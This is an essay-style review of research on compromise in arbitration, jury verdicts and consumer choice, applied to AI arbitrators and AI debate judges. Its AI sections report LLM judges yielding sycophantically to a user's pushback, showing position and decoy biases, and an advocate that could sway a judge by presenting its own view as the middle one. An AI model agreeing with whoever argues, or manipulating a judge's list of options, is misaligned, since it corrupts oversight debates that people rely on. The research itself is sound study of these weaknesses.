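Hoadley and Watts point out in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* that providers also get the first choice of firm. In the last quarter of 2025, one firm ruled for the provider in 99.4% of its cases and another in 54.5%, and the firms that favoured providers most got the most cases. The Niskanen Center, a policy institute, cites a reported award of $440,000 for an operation that surgeons advertise at $15,000 to $25,000. Insurers may have contributed to such results, since they often offered only the benchmark or nothing. Final-offer arbitration doesn't restrain demands if the arbitrator favours the party that makes them.

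### Do the parties settle more often?

Stevens wanted a procedure so risky that the parties would settle to avoid it. In New Jersey, the share of police negotiations that went to arbitration fell from 49% in 1978 to 30% in 1980. Ashenfelter and Bloom think the parties were learning what arbitrators wanted, which could have happened under either rule. The method has discouraged few disputes over medical bills. The government expected about 22,000 a year, but providers started 2.6 million in 2025.

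Bazerman and Farber cite several field and laboratory studies in which parties settled more often under final-offer than under conventional arbitration, but they found this hard to explain. Negotiators are usually too optimistic. In one experiment, they gave their own offer a 68% chance of being chosen on average, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. Optimists settle only if they fear the risk of arbitration enough, and Bazerman and Farber calculated that conventional arbitration is often riskier than final-offer arbitration, because risk-averse parties keep their final offers close together. For moderately risk-averse parties, the range of settlements that both would prefer to arbitration was more than twice as wide under conventional rules. They suggest that final-offer arbitration may work instead because a concession in bargaining gives less away when the best final offers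 are close together, and because the rule makes each side think about how its offer will look to somebody else.

Later experiments suggested the opposite. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004), 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 in each of 20 short rounds. If a pair failed to agree in an arbitration round, a computer drew a fair settlement at random (mean 500, standard deviation 60) and applied that round's arbitration rule. Pairs agreed more often under conventional than under final-offer arbitration, although the difference was statistically significant in only some analyses. An earlier experiment by Ashenfelter and others had the same result, but it gave participants different information about the arbitrator under each rule.

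These results don't refute the chilling argument. In Dickinson's conventional rounds, the computer imposed the figure it had drawn and ignored the offers, so *w* was zero and exaggerating an offer could not change the award. The experiment therefore compared final-offer arbitration with an arbitrator who has no compromise bias. It did not test whether final-offer arbitration produces more settlements than an arbitrator who splits the difference.

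### Combined arbitration

Brams and Merrill (1986), in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, proposed a repair. Under *combined arbitration*, the arbitrator first forms her view of the fair award. If it lies between the two offers, she must pick the nearer one. If it lies outside them, she awards her own figure. (If the offers meet or cross, final-offer rules apply.)

This should bring the offers together. If they start at 87.5 and 112.5 again and the union asks for one more, the higher demand now helps only when the arbitrator's view is between 100 and 112.5, because above 112.5 she awards her own figure. This happens about 40% of the time, so the average gain is 0.4, but the average loss is still 0.5. The union should therefore ask for less, and the employer should offer more. The same is true at every smaller gap, so in theory the offers meet at the median if the distribution is symmetric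 with a single peak and the parties agree on it.

Nobody had used combined arbitration in a real dispute when Dickinson tested it. The students failed to agree more often under it than under any other rule, though the difference from final-offer arbitration was not significant. Their offers did not meet either, and were typically 2.5 standard deviations apart, about as far as under the other rules. The theory predicts almost exactly this gap for final-offer arbitration, but the match may be a coincidence, since the students seem to have made similar offers under every rule.

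Dickinson attributes this to optimism. Parties who each expect to win have little reason to concede. In his other experiments, the side that wanted a low figure expected the computer's figure to average 466, and the side that wanted a high one expected 524. The true average was 500, and both sides had seen 100 earlier draws. The incentives may also be too small to notice. With offers of 95 and 105 in the earlier example, a union that lowers its demand by 1 gains less than 0.01 on average.

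### Awards the arbitrator believes wrong

The main drawback of final-offer arbitration is that the arbitrator must often impose an award she thinks is wrong. If she thinks 100 is fair and the offers are 87.5 and 112.5, either choice misses by 12.5. Across the normal distribution in that example, the award misses her view by 6.6 on average. A conventional arbitrator facing the same midpoint would miss her own view by about 8 × *w*. This is at most 2.1 with Bazerman and Farber's shrinking weight, which starts at about 0.26, and 7.0 with Bloom's estimate of 0.88. By this measure, final-offer arbitration produces better awards only if *w* is above about 0.8. The comparison is rough because it treats the arbitrator's view as the standard of fairness and assumes that the two sides' exaggerations cancel out.

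Evidence from New Jersey also favours letting the arbitrator choose the figure. The state's default changed from final-offer to conventional arbitration in 1996, and Kong and colleagues used the change to estimate a model of both systems. They found that the arbitrator learns less of what the parties know about the case under conventional arbitration, but that the system performs better overall because she is free to choose the award. Losing outright may also cause harm. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) found that arrest rates fell and reported crime rose in the months after New Jersey police lost a final-offer case, compared with the months after a win. But Mas compared losing with winning, so his result doesn't show whether a compromise award would have done less harm.

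The problem can be worse when several issues are in dispute and each party submits a single package. Stevens warned that the arbitrator might have to choose between two unworkable packages. She can avoid this if the rules let her decide issue by issue, but then she can still split the verdict by giving one side the wages and the other the sick leave. Powers defends whole packages. In his model, both parties do best by keeping every part of the package reasonable, and the greater risk gives them more reason to settle. Iowa gave arbitrators in public-sector disputes a third option, the recommendation of a neutral third party.

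All these problems arise because the fair award may lie between the offers. In some disputes one of the two positions must be right, as in the builder's claim for 100 or nothing, or an AI debate between a true answer and a false one. A judge who has to pick a side in such a dispute can always pick the correct one, but she can't say how sure she is.

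## Commercial arbitration awards and the AI arbitrator

Commercial arbitrators mostly decide claims for money under an existing contract, like the builder's claim for 100. They can usually award any sum, so they could split the difference, and many business lawyers believe they do. The lawyers call this "splitting the baby", after the biblical story in which King Solomon threatens to cut in half a child that two women claimed. Researchers have checked this belief against thousands of real awards. Since November 2025, an AI system trained on past awards has been available to draft new ones.

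### The reputation

Shontz, Kipperman and Soma surveyed corporate lawyers for the research organisation RAND in *Business-to-Business Arbitration in the United States* (2011). *Challenging the “Splitting the Baby” Myth in International Arbitration* (Weber, Pascuzzo and colleagues, 2014) reports that, of the 121 respondents, 28% strongly agreed that arbitrators tend to split the baby, 43% agreed and 14% disagreed. The lawyers who used arbitration clauses most often tended to reject the idea.

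That survey measured a general belief. A 2012 survey by Queen Mary, University of London and the law firm White & Case asked people about their own cases and got much lower figures. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2012) reported that company lawyers thought arbitrators had split the baby in 20% of their arbitrations, and lawyers in private practice said 18%. Arbitrators put the figure at 5%, according to Weber and colleagues. A lawyer whose client wins half its claim may think the arbitrator compromised, even if the arbitrator considers the award carefully calculated.

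Arbitration providers lose business because of the belief that arbitrators split the difference. In a 1997 survey cited in *Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013), about half the chief lawyers of large American companies gave compromise decisions as one reason for avoiding arbitration. *Putting the Baby to Rest* (Greenbaum, 2015) mentions an analysis of contracts from 21 of the largest public corporations, which found mandatory arbitration in 77% of their consumer contracts but only 6% of their contracts with other businesses. RAND put this down partly to arbitration's reputation for splitting the difference.

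### What the awards look like

An average can make all-or-nothing awards look like compromises. Drahozal (2008) describes a study by Keer and Naimark of 54 international awards, in which claimants received an average of 50.5% of what they had demanded. But 17 claimants received nothing, 19 received everything, and the other 18 awards were spread out in between.

Most of the data come from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations. The studies define the middle differently, and the definition strongly affects the result.

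| AAA awards | Number | What counts as the middle | Share in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, studied in 2000 | 4,479 | 21–80% of the claim | about 28% |
| International, 1995–2000 | 54 | Anything between nothing and the full claim | 33% |
| International, 2005 | 111 | 41–60% of the claim | 7% |
| Employment, 2008 | 440 | 20–80% of the claim | 15.6% |
| Between businesses, 2017 | 2,547 | 41–60% of the claim | 5.5% |

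The lowest figure for split awards comes from the AAA's own staff. Boyle and Lewin (2019), in *ADR Does Not Mean Splitting the Baby*, report that 94.5% of the 2017 awards favoured one party or the other, and they recommend the figures as an answer to companies that fear split awards. The 94.5% includes awards of 61% of the claim, counted as favouring the claimant, and awards of 40%, counted as favouring the respondent. More awards count as split if the band is wider. In the 2005 sample, 7% of awards were between 41% and 60% of the claim, but about 28% were between 21% and 80%.

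Even so, fewer awards fall in the middle than an even spread from nothing to the full claim would produce. That spread would put 20% of awards in the narrow band and 60% in the wide one.

Colvin and Pike, researchers at Cornell University, had less at stake, although they depended on the AAA for access to its files. They found a U-shaped distribution in employment cases, with most awards near nothing or near the full claim. They also looked for a subtler kind of splitting, in which an arbitrator keeps both sides happy by letting each win about half the time. Employees who sued under an arbitration agreement drafted by the employer won only 24.7% of their cases, which doesn't fit that theory.

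Greenbaum examined a random sample of more than 400 confidential commercial awards and concluded that compromise awards were too rare to matter. They were more common between two companies than when one party was a consumer. Former judges were no less likely to compromise than other lawyers.

Weber and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and reached a similar conclusion about international arbitration. They were four lawyers mentored by the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg in a programme for young arbitration practitioners, so they too belonged to the profession they were defending. Some of the older numbers they repeat can't be right. They report that in a 1992 AAA study at least 40% of claimants won everything, but only 25% won at least four-fifths of their claim.

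The many awards of exactly nothing are better evidence against a pull towards the middle than the small number of awards near 50%. Suppose the claimant wants 100, the respondent offers nothing and the facts support nothing. In the wage model, an arbitrator who puts a weight of 0.36 on the midpoint (Bazerman and Farber's main estimate) would award 18. Even a weight of 0.14 would produce an award of 7, so an arbitrator who awards nothing has given the midpoint no weight.

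The law may explain this difference from wage arbitration. Colvin and Pike note that courts first decide whether the defendant is liable and then how much it owes, and they think employment arbitrators do much the same. A claimant who fails at the first step gets nothing, however sympathetic the arbitrator is. Wage arbitrators have no such step, because the workers will be paid something regardless.

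A pull towards the middle could still affect the second step, and figures that combine all cases would hide much of it. Among employees suing under employer-drafted agreements, 7.9% received between 20% and 80% of their claim, but only about a quarter won anything, so that is roughly a third of the winners. This comparison is approximate because Colvin and Pike could not calculate the share awarded in every case. When the claim was over $500,000, the most common result was no award, and the next most common was less than 20% of the claim. Those results are well below the midpoint, so they look more like scepticism about inflated claims than like splitting.

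### Partial awards without compromise

An award in the middle isn't necessarily a compromise either. Suppose a contractor claims 60 for unpaid invoices and 40 for delays that the client caused. The arbitrator finds that the client owes the invoices but did not cause the delays. She awards 60 of the 100 claimed, although she decided each part entirely for one side.

The more items a claim has, the more often this will happen. If a claim has ten equal items, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the total awarded will be between 40% and 60% of the claim about two times in three, whereas with a single item it will never be in that range. Soia Mentschikoff studied American commercial awards in 1961 and found that half were all-or-nothing. She thought arbitrators had reached the others by striking out items that the facts or the law didn't support.

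But an arbitrator could also use the items to hide a compromise, by deciding the invoices in the contractor's favor because she has decided the delays in the client's. The total would again be 60. A researcher who had the decision on every item would still need to know whether one decision had influenced another.

Most of these studies also leave out the respondent's position, dividing the award by the claim as if the respondent had always offered nothing. If the respondent admits owing 50 of the 100 claimed, an award of 50 is a complete victory for the respondent, and splitting the difference would give 75. The AAA would count the award of 50 as midrange and the award of 75 as a clear win for the claimant.

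Weber and colleagues concede that the amounts alone can't settle the question and recommend studying the arbitrator's reasoning instead. But written reasons can hide the influence of the offers, as they did in Bloom's wage experiment.

Compromise seems most likely where damages are hard to calculate. Weber and colleagues quote a critic who thinks tribunals hearing disputes between investors and states simply take the middle of the two sides' valuations. Many such tribunals have three members, two of them chosen by the parties, and they may have to bargain until two members agree. A single AI judge has no colleagues to bargain with, so it lacks this reason to compromise.

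Franck, van Aaken and colleagues (2017) avoided some of these problems by running an experiment, reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*. They gave short invented disputes, with some details varied at random, to people at a 2014 arbitration congress in Miami, 262 of whom had served as international arbitrators. They concluded that arbitrators were unlikely merely to split the difference, but found that they were susceptible to anchoring, meaning that their estimates were drawn towards a number they had just seen. If that number is the claimant's demand, an anchored arbitrator would raise her award when the demand rose, just as one who splits the difference would. An experimenter therefore needs to vary the respondent's figure as well to distinguish the two.

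### The AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025, the AAA and its international division announced that their AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It decides cases only from written submissions, without a hearing, and both parties must agree to use it. The developers trained it on the AAA's past construction awards, then refined it with examples labelled by experts.

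*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes the procedure. After the claimant files a case and the respondent answers, the system extracts the claims, organises the submissions and summarises the dispute. The parties check that it has represented their submissions correctly, and the system then drafts an award from the evidence and the applicable law. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, may revise or reject it, and signs the final award.

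Neither AAA-ICDR's announcement nor Gorer's overview gives figures on how the system's awards compare with the claims. Gorer reports only the AAA's estimates that the system saves 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost. Studies of human awards can't substitute for these figures, because none of them covers documents-only construction cases separately. Construction claims often consist of many items, so partial awards would be unsurprising even from a system with no compromise bias.

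Gorer warns that a system trained on past awards may reproduce their biases. If arbitrators have leaned towards the middle when damages were uncertain, a system that learned to match their awards would learn to do the same, because the awards don't show how much of each sum came from the evidence and how much from the lean. Experts who label examples could correct the lean, but only if they noticed it and didn't share it.

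Training could also create a compromise bias that the arbitrators never had. In a hypothetical set of past awards, half the claimants received everything and half received nothing, and the system can't tell the two kinds of case apart. If its developers train it to predict the share awarded with the smallest squared error, its best answer is 50% every time, even though no arbitrator in the set made such an award. A judge with that goal would award the builder 50 for the same reason. A language model trained to imitate the text of the awards should instead give some claimants everything and others nothing. AAA-ICDR's announcement doesn't specify the training goal, so either result is possible.

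The human arbitrator may catch such errors, but Gorer points out that people who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept even wrong ones, which psychologists call automation bias. The draft figure is also an anchor. An arbitrator who would have awarded 30 on her own might reduce a draft award of 50 to 40 and think she had corrected it.

The AAA could test its system on closed files by changing only the claim, the method used in the wage experiments, because the file in a documents-only case contains everything the arbitrator saw. It could also compare the system's drafts with the signed awards to see how often arbitrators change the amount, and in which direction.

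### How far lawyers' arguments sway an AI judge

The evidence is better on how AI judges respond to opposing lawyers, though not on whether they compromise. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) extends a study the pair first released in April 2026. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either answer. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The AI judges were language models in 20 configurations, which varied the model and how much it reasoned before answering.

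For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random, with one argument for each party, each from a different advocate. They put the arguments in random order and gave the same material to every judge. Each judge had to reason step by step and then name the party that should win. On average, each advocate argued both sides equally often, so if a judge ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time.

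The choice of advocate influenced all 20 judges. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this influence is legitimate, since a better advocate may raise a better point. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so content mattered to some extent. But two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments didn't share the AI judges' low opinion of the weakest advocate, and they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

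Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of the trials, depending on the judge. Some of the changes came from position bias, but judges with no overall preference for the first or second position also changed some of their decisions.

Finally, they held one-sided hearings. Each judge decided the case without any arguments, and then decided it again after reading an argument against its first answer. The table shows five of the judges.

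| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Reversed order changes the winner | One-sided argument changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The second and third columns suggest that GPT-5 nano couldn't identify the stronger argument, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first. It gave in to most one-sided arguments, and when it was given both sides, reversing their order changed its verdict about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 seldom gave in to a one-sided argument, which suggests that they had assessed the case independently. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

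The one-sided results also depended on how the experimenters presented the argument. When the conversation included Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answer, followed by a user's argument against it, the model changed its verdict in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with the user. They think a two-sided hearing largely removes the problem, because the model then has no single user position to agree with.

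That may hold only because the judge had to name a winner. If a judge tends to agree with whoever is arguing, a middle verdict would let it agree partly with both sides. Suttle and Lillis could not observe this. The closest result to a split was an occasional reply that named both parties, which they treated as a misreading of the instructions. They discarded only 35 of about 24,000 trials because the reply named no clear winner, and all 35 came from small models.

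Some of the reversals could also be cases the AI judge would have called a tie if it hadn't had to pick a winner. Rerunning the trials with a tie allowed, or with the judge giving a probability for each party, would show whether it moves to the middle in the same cases where its verdicts are unstable. But the real judges disagreed about all 15 cases, so a probability near 50% might be reasonable.

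## The compromise effect in shoppers, jurors and language models

Experiments on shoppers show that adding a new option can change how people choose between the old ones. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more appealing when a new option makes it the middle one. Letting an AI judge declare a tie could therefore change how it chooses between the two advocates, even when it has no use for the tie.

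### Three cameras

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) showed students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue and asked which they would choose. One group of 106 chose between two cameras, and another of 115 chose among three.

| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
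| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

The expensive camera took its share entirely from the cheapest one, although the middle camera was much more like it.

Economists usually assume that a shopper values each product independently of the others on offer and buys the one with the highest value. A shopper who prefers the cheapest camera to the middle one shouldn't reverse that preference because a third camera appears. Because tastes differ, an experimenter who compares groups of shoppers needs a rule about shares. Simonson and Tversky derived the *betweenness inequality*, which holds under plausible assumptions about tastes. Under this rule, a new extreme option should take a larger proportion of the middle option's buyers than of the opposite extreme's, because people who want the top camera would mostly have bought the next best. If the 7000i had taken all its buyers from the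 middle camera, the shares would have been 50%, 29% and 21%, from the cheapest camera to the most expensive. If it had taken equally from both, the two older cameras would have had 39.5% each. Either way, the middle camera should have had at most half of the choices that didn't go to the 7000i, but it had 72%.

Under a simpler rule, *regularity*, adding an option can't raise another option's share. The middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57%, but in groups of this size the increase could be due to chance, and the compromise effect doesn't depend on it.

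Simonson and Tversky tested whether the effect arose because the second group learned something from the third camera, such as how good cameras can get. They had people look through five cameras, including these three, before choosing from two or three of them, and the effect remained.

An extreme option can produce the compromise effect even when it isn't for sale. In an experiment from Simonson's 1989 paper, people chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. In the group shown only those two, 43% chose the 14-hour battery. The share was 34% in a group also shown an out-of-stock 10-hour battery, and 60% in a group also shown an out-of-stock 16-hour battery.

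### Why people choose the middle

Simonson and Tversky's explanation is that people compare the options with one another and give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages. Suppose a basic, a middling and a fancy camera are spaced one step apart in both quality and price, and a shopper counts every disadvantage double. Compared with each other, the basic and middling cameras each have one advantage and one disadvantage, so each scores 1 − 2 = −1 and they tie. Adding the fancy camera brings a second comparison. The basic camera is two steps cheaper than the fancy one but two steps worse, which adds 2 − 4 = −2 and brings its total to −3. The middling camera is only one step from the fancy one, so its total is −2. The fancy camera also totals −3, so the middling one now wins, even though it hasn't changed.

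People can also avoid one extreme more than the other. In a test with cassette players, people who chose between a $40 player and a $150 player divided almost evenly, 51% to 49%. When a $65 player was also available, 48% chose it, 43% chose the $150 player, and 9% chose the $40 one. Simonson and Tversky call this *polarization* and found it repeatedly when options differed in quality and price. People avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that quality is the goal of a purchase and price only the means.

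Another explanation is that a middle option is easy to defend. People who thought aloud while choosing often justified the middle option as a compromise between the extremes. If this explanation is right, the compromise effect should grow when people expect to answer for their choice. AcaWiki's *Choice Based on Reasons*, a summary of Simonson's 1989 paper, reports that a related effect, the *attraction effect*, was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them. The attraction effect is the rise in an option's appeal when people can compare it with a similar but clearly worse one. For instance, a microwave oven at 35% off became more popular when the shop also offered a similar oven at only 10% off.

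How much the need to justify a choice influences the compromise effect seems to depend on the options. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) found that people treat balance, meaning similar scores on both attributes, as a reason to choose an option. It also found that balance changes how much the need to justify a choice affects people's dislike of extremes. A judge who has to give reasons may therefore look for a balanced verdict, which isn't always the middle option.

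Choosing the middle can also be sensible. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a theory in which a shopper doesn't know how good a camera she needs, but knows that her needs are about average. If shops stock what people want, the middle of the range is a reasonable guess. An arbitrator who learns from the parties' offers reasons similarly. The five-camera experiment is evidence that this theory doesn't fully explain the compromise effect, because both groups had seen the same range before they chose.

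Simonson and Tversky expected the effect to be weak when people have settled preferences, such as always buying the same brand, and stronger when they are unsure what the options are worth. They also suspected that it would shrink if people rated each option separately instead of comparing them. If they were right, a debate judge would be more prone to the effect on both counts, because she knows less than the advocates and hears the two answers set against each other.

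### Jurors and the list of verdicts

Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, looked for the same effect in legal decisions. In one of their five experiments, people read a short summary of a case in which a woman had poisoned her husband. The prosecution and the defence agreed on the relevant facts, so participants only had to name the crime. It was manslaughter if she had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, and murder otherwise. One group chose between these two verdicts. A second group could also choose murder with special circumstances, a more serious crime.

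| Verdict | Share with two verdicts | Share with three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | 47% | 19% |
| Murder | 53% | 39% |
| Murder with special circumstances | not offered | 42% |

The woman's state of mind doesn't depend on how many kinds of murder the law recognises, so about 47% of the second group should still have chosen manslaughter, but only 19% did. Ordinary murder had been about as popular as manslaughter, but it was twice as popular as manslaughter once it was the middle verdict.

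This fits the definition of a compromise effect, but the jurors as a whole didn't become more moderate. The harshest verdict was the most popular, and the share who chose some kind of murder rose from 53% to 81%. A prosecutor who wants a murder conviction would therefore gain by adding a graver charge. The result may be partly polarization, since neither group had only the two kinds of murder to choose from.

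The third verdict may have given the jurors a hint, because its list of special circumstances could draw attention to the means and motive of a killing. A planned poisoning sounds less like an act of extreme emotion. Kelman and colleagues ran another experiment to control for this.

Neil Vidmar had earlier tested what happens when the middle verdicts are missing. Kaplan and Simon, in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, report that 54% of his mock jurors acquitted the defendant when the only alternative was first-degree murder. When they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter, 8% acquitted him. This change could happen without any bias, because a juror who believes the defendant committed manslaughter must acquit him or convict him of something worse if first-degree murder is the only possible conviction. Adding a tie option to an AI debate makes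 the verdicts ambiguous in the same way, because some judges will call a tie after being drawn to that option, while others believed all along that neither side had won.

Prosecutors act as if they expect some jurors to choose a milder verdict as a compromise. A judge may let a jury consider a *lesser-included offence*, a milder crime that forms part of the one charged, such as manslaughter within murder. Orzach and Spurr (2008), in *Lesser-included offenses*, note that prosecutors often object to this, and take the objections as evidence that juries don't follow the law strictly. If jurors considered manslaughter only after rejecting murder, the extra option could only help the prosecutor, by turning some acquittals into convictions. Prosecutors who object presumably fear that it will also turn some murder convictions into manslaughter convictions.

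Orzach and Spurr explain this with a model in which each juror chooses the verdict with the highest expected utility. If a juror thinks murder 70% likely and strongly wants to avoid both freeing a killer and convicting someone of too serious a crime, manslaughter may be her best choice even if she has no compromise bias. Similarly, 70 was the best award for the judge in the builder's case who wanted to minimise squared error. To show that the list of options itself affected a juror's choice, an experimenter must add an option that shouldn't affect the choice between the others, as Kelman and colleagues did.

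New options can also change what the old ones mean. In 2017 experiments reported in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon asked mock jurors about a person who had harmed someone. The jurors were less likely to say that the person had acted "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead. Mott and Solomon describe this as a narrowing of the concept. An AI judge may react the same way to its list of labels. If the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", it may label an answer with a small error "correct". If "partly correct" is also on the list, "correct" may come to mean "free of errors", and the judge would then choose the middle label more often even without a preference for compromise.

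### When two strong cases make people more certain

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) summarises earlier findings that people who face a compelling case on both sides still reach confident, polarized decisions. This suggests that conflicting evidence pushes people away from the middle.

Zamir and Teichman (2015), in *ניתוח התנהגותי של החלטות שיפוטיות* ("A Behavioural Analysis of Judicial Decisions"), describe how this happens. People who decide legal cases build a story that accounts for the evidence. The evidence affects which story they believe, but the emerging story also affects how much weight they give each piece of evidence. For example, a witness seems more or less reliable depending on whether their testimony fits the story. By the end, evidence that was ambiguous at first appears to point one way. People are mostly unaware of this because they don't remember how they first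 judged the evidence.

In one experiment, the researchers introduced new evidence strong enough to make some participants change their verdict. Those who switched were no less confident in their final verdict than those who hadn't. In another, people were more confident in one side's story when the other side presented evidence that gave its own story no real support than when it presented none.

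These findings are about people, but they are closer to an oversight debate than the camera experiment is, because the participants had to work out what had happened. They weaken the case for expecting a judge to end up near 50% simply because both advocates were good. They don't contradict the compromise effect, which is about choosing from a list of options. A juror could be certain that the woman intended to kill her husband and still prefer ordinary murder because it is the middle charge.

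Students who read a one-page summary may also behave differently from real judges, who have training, more time and more reason to care. But in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) argue that the bias is stronger in a real courtroom, so simple experiments give only a lower bound. Judges there are busy and hear a great deal of irrelevant material, which gives whatever stands out more influence. The paper doesn't compare the two settings directly. If complexity does strengthen the bias, a good debate should reduce it, since the advocates are supposed to narrow a large dispute to one point, such as whether a passport will arrive in time.

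### Language models choosing between candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and hire one person for a job with two equally important qualifications. In their example, one candidate for a nursing job has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other has 6 and 3. They then added a third candidate and measured how often the model still chose the first candidate. They covered six occupations and put the candidates in every possible order, because the order and letter labels strongly influenced both models.

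Their main subject was the attraction effect. A third candidate with 2 and 5 years is worse than the first candidate in both respects, so his presence shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. But it made both models more likely to choose the first candidate, and GPT-4 showed the larger effect on average. Warning the models about such decoys didn't remove the effect.

Valkanova and Yordanov also found strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4, and weaker ones in GPT-3.5, when they tried other qualifications for the third candidate. When the third candidate had 1 and 8 years, for example, the first candidate was in the middle, and GPT-4 chose him more often. When the third candidate was the most balanced, GPT-4 chose the first much less often.

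The prompt partly explains this, because it specified extensive expertise in both skills, which is a good reason to hire a candidate with 4 and 5 years. But it doesn't explain why adding a candidate with 1 and 8 should help the one with 3 and 6 against the one with 6 and 3. The latter two are equally balanced, and all three have nine years in total.

This is direct evidence that a language model can show a compromise effect, though it comes from a map of many possible third candidates rather than an experiment designed to test for it. The recruiter also heard no advocates and had no fact to establish. A newer model may behave differently, especially since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from each other.

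Researchers also can't assume that a model will choose as people do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of survey respondents by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.20. Peng and colleagues identified five distortions, including "hyper-rationality". If that extends to choosing consistently from a list, a model might show a smaller compromise effect than people do, but we can't tell from the overall figures because they combine many kinds of question.

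The twins' answers also varied less than people's, but answers can vary less without being pulled towards the middle. For example, people's answers on a seven-point scale might run from 3 to 7 while their twins all answer 6, two points above the midpoint of 4.

### A judge with two advocates

The compromise effect can't occur in a forced choice between two answers, because there is no middle option. A judge who gives a sum or a probability has to construct the middle herself. The camera and jury experiments don't cover that situation, since participants chose from a list they were given. Wage arbitration is a closer comparison.

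The experiments are most relevant to AI judges that may choose a tie or an intermediate verdict. The closest comparison is the cassette player experiment, where the new option was the middle one, rather than the camera experiment, which added an extreme option. About half of the people chose the middle cassette player, which took a far larger share from one of the original options than from the other. Suppose an AI judge behaved the same way. Over 100 debates, it picks side A 49 times and side B 51 times when it has to choose, but when it may call a tie, it returns 43 wins for A, 9 for B and 48 ties. An experimenter who discarded the ties would report that A won 83% of the decided debates, compared with 49% when the judge had to choose. How AI judges actually behave when offered a tie is a question for separate experiments.

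An advocate could exploit a longer list of verdicts. Suppose one AI system argues that a software flaw is minor and another argues that it is serious. If the judge can also rate the flaw "critical", then "serious" becomes the middle verdict and may gain support without any new evidence. The battery experiment suggests that mentioning the critical rating might be enough, even if the judge can't choose it. The designer of the debate can limit this effect by fixing the list in advance, but can't easily stop an advocate from describing a more extreme position and presenting its own as the moderate one.

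The compromise effect may be smaller in debates about facts. Simonson and Tversky told their participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and a mid-range camera does offer some of the quality of the expensive one and some of the savings of the cheap one. A verdict halfway between a true answer and a false one has no comparable advantage. Arnesen and colleagues told their judges that one side must be right, which gave them good reason to rule out the middle. Judges lack that reason when the verdict is a matter of degree, such as how severe a flaw is.

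The software debate would also make a good test. An experimenter could give the same speeches to a judge in many separate sessions, offering "minor" and "serious" in half of them and adding "critical" in the other half. The judge should be told that the list was chosen at random, so that it doesn't treat the extra rating as a hint. If the ratio of "serious" to "minor" verdicts is higher when "critical" is on the list, the judge has a compromise effect. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so the experimenter needn't know how bad the flaw is, but the results can't show which list produced the better verdicts.

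## AI judges on questions that divide people: the No-Consensus Benchmark

The closest published test of whether AI judges split the difference uses questions on which people disagree. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had language models judge debates about such questions, with ties allowed. The judges took a side in about two-thirds of the debates, although the same models mostly gave neutral answers when asked the questions directly. This looks like the opposite of compromise bias. But the models called ties about five times as often after a debate as after comparing two short texts, so the results are mixed.

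### The questions

Radharapu and colleagues at Meta collected about 900 questions from ten datasets into the No-Consensus Benchmark. Each question has two answers that a reasonable person could defend.

| Category | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2 | Should one patient undergo a procedure that will paralyse him, to save four others from paralysis? |
| Causal ambiguity | 1 | Did a father who was late to collect his son cause the boy's injury in a car crash? |
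| Linguistic inference | 1 | Which of two events better explains how a very short story ended? |
| Matters of taste | 1 | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Known unknowns | 1 | Are there parallel universes? |
| Controversial questions | 2 | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
| Social and cultural norms | 2 | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

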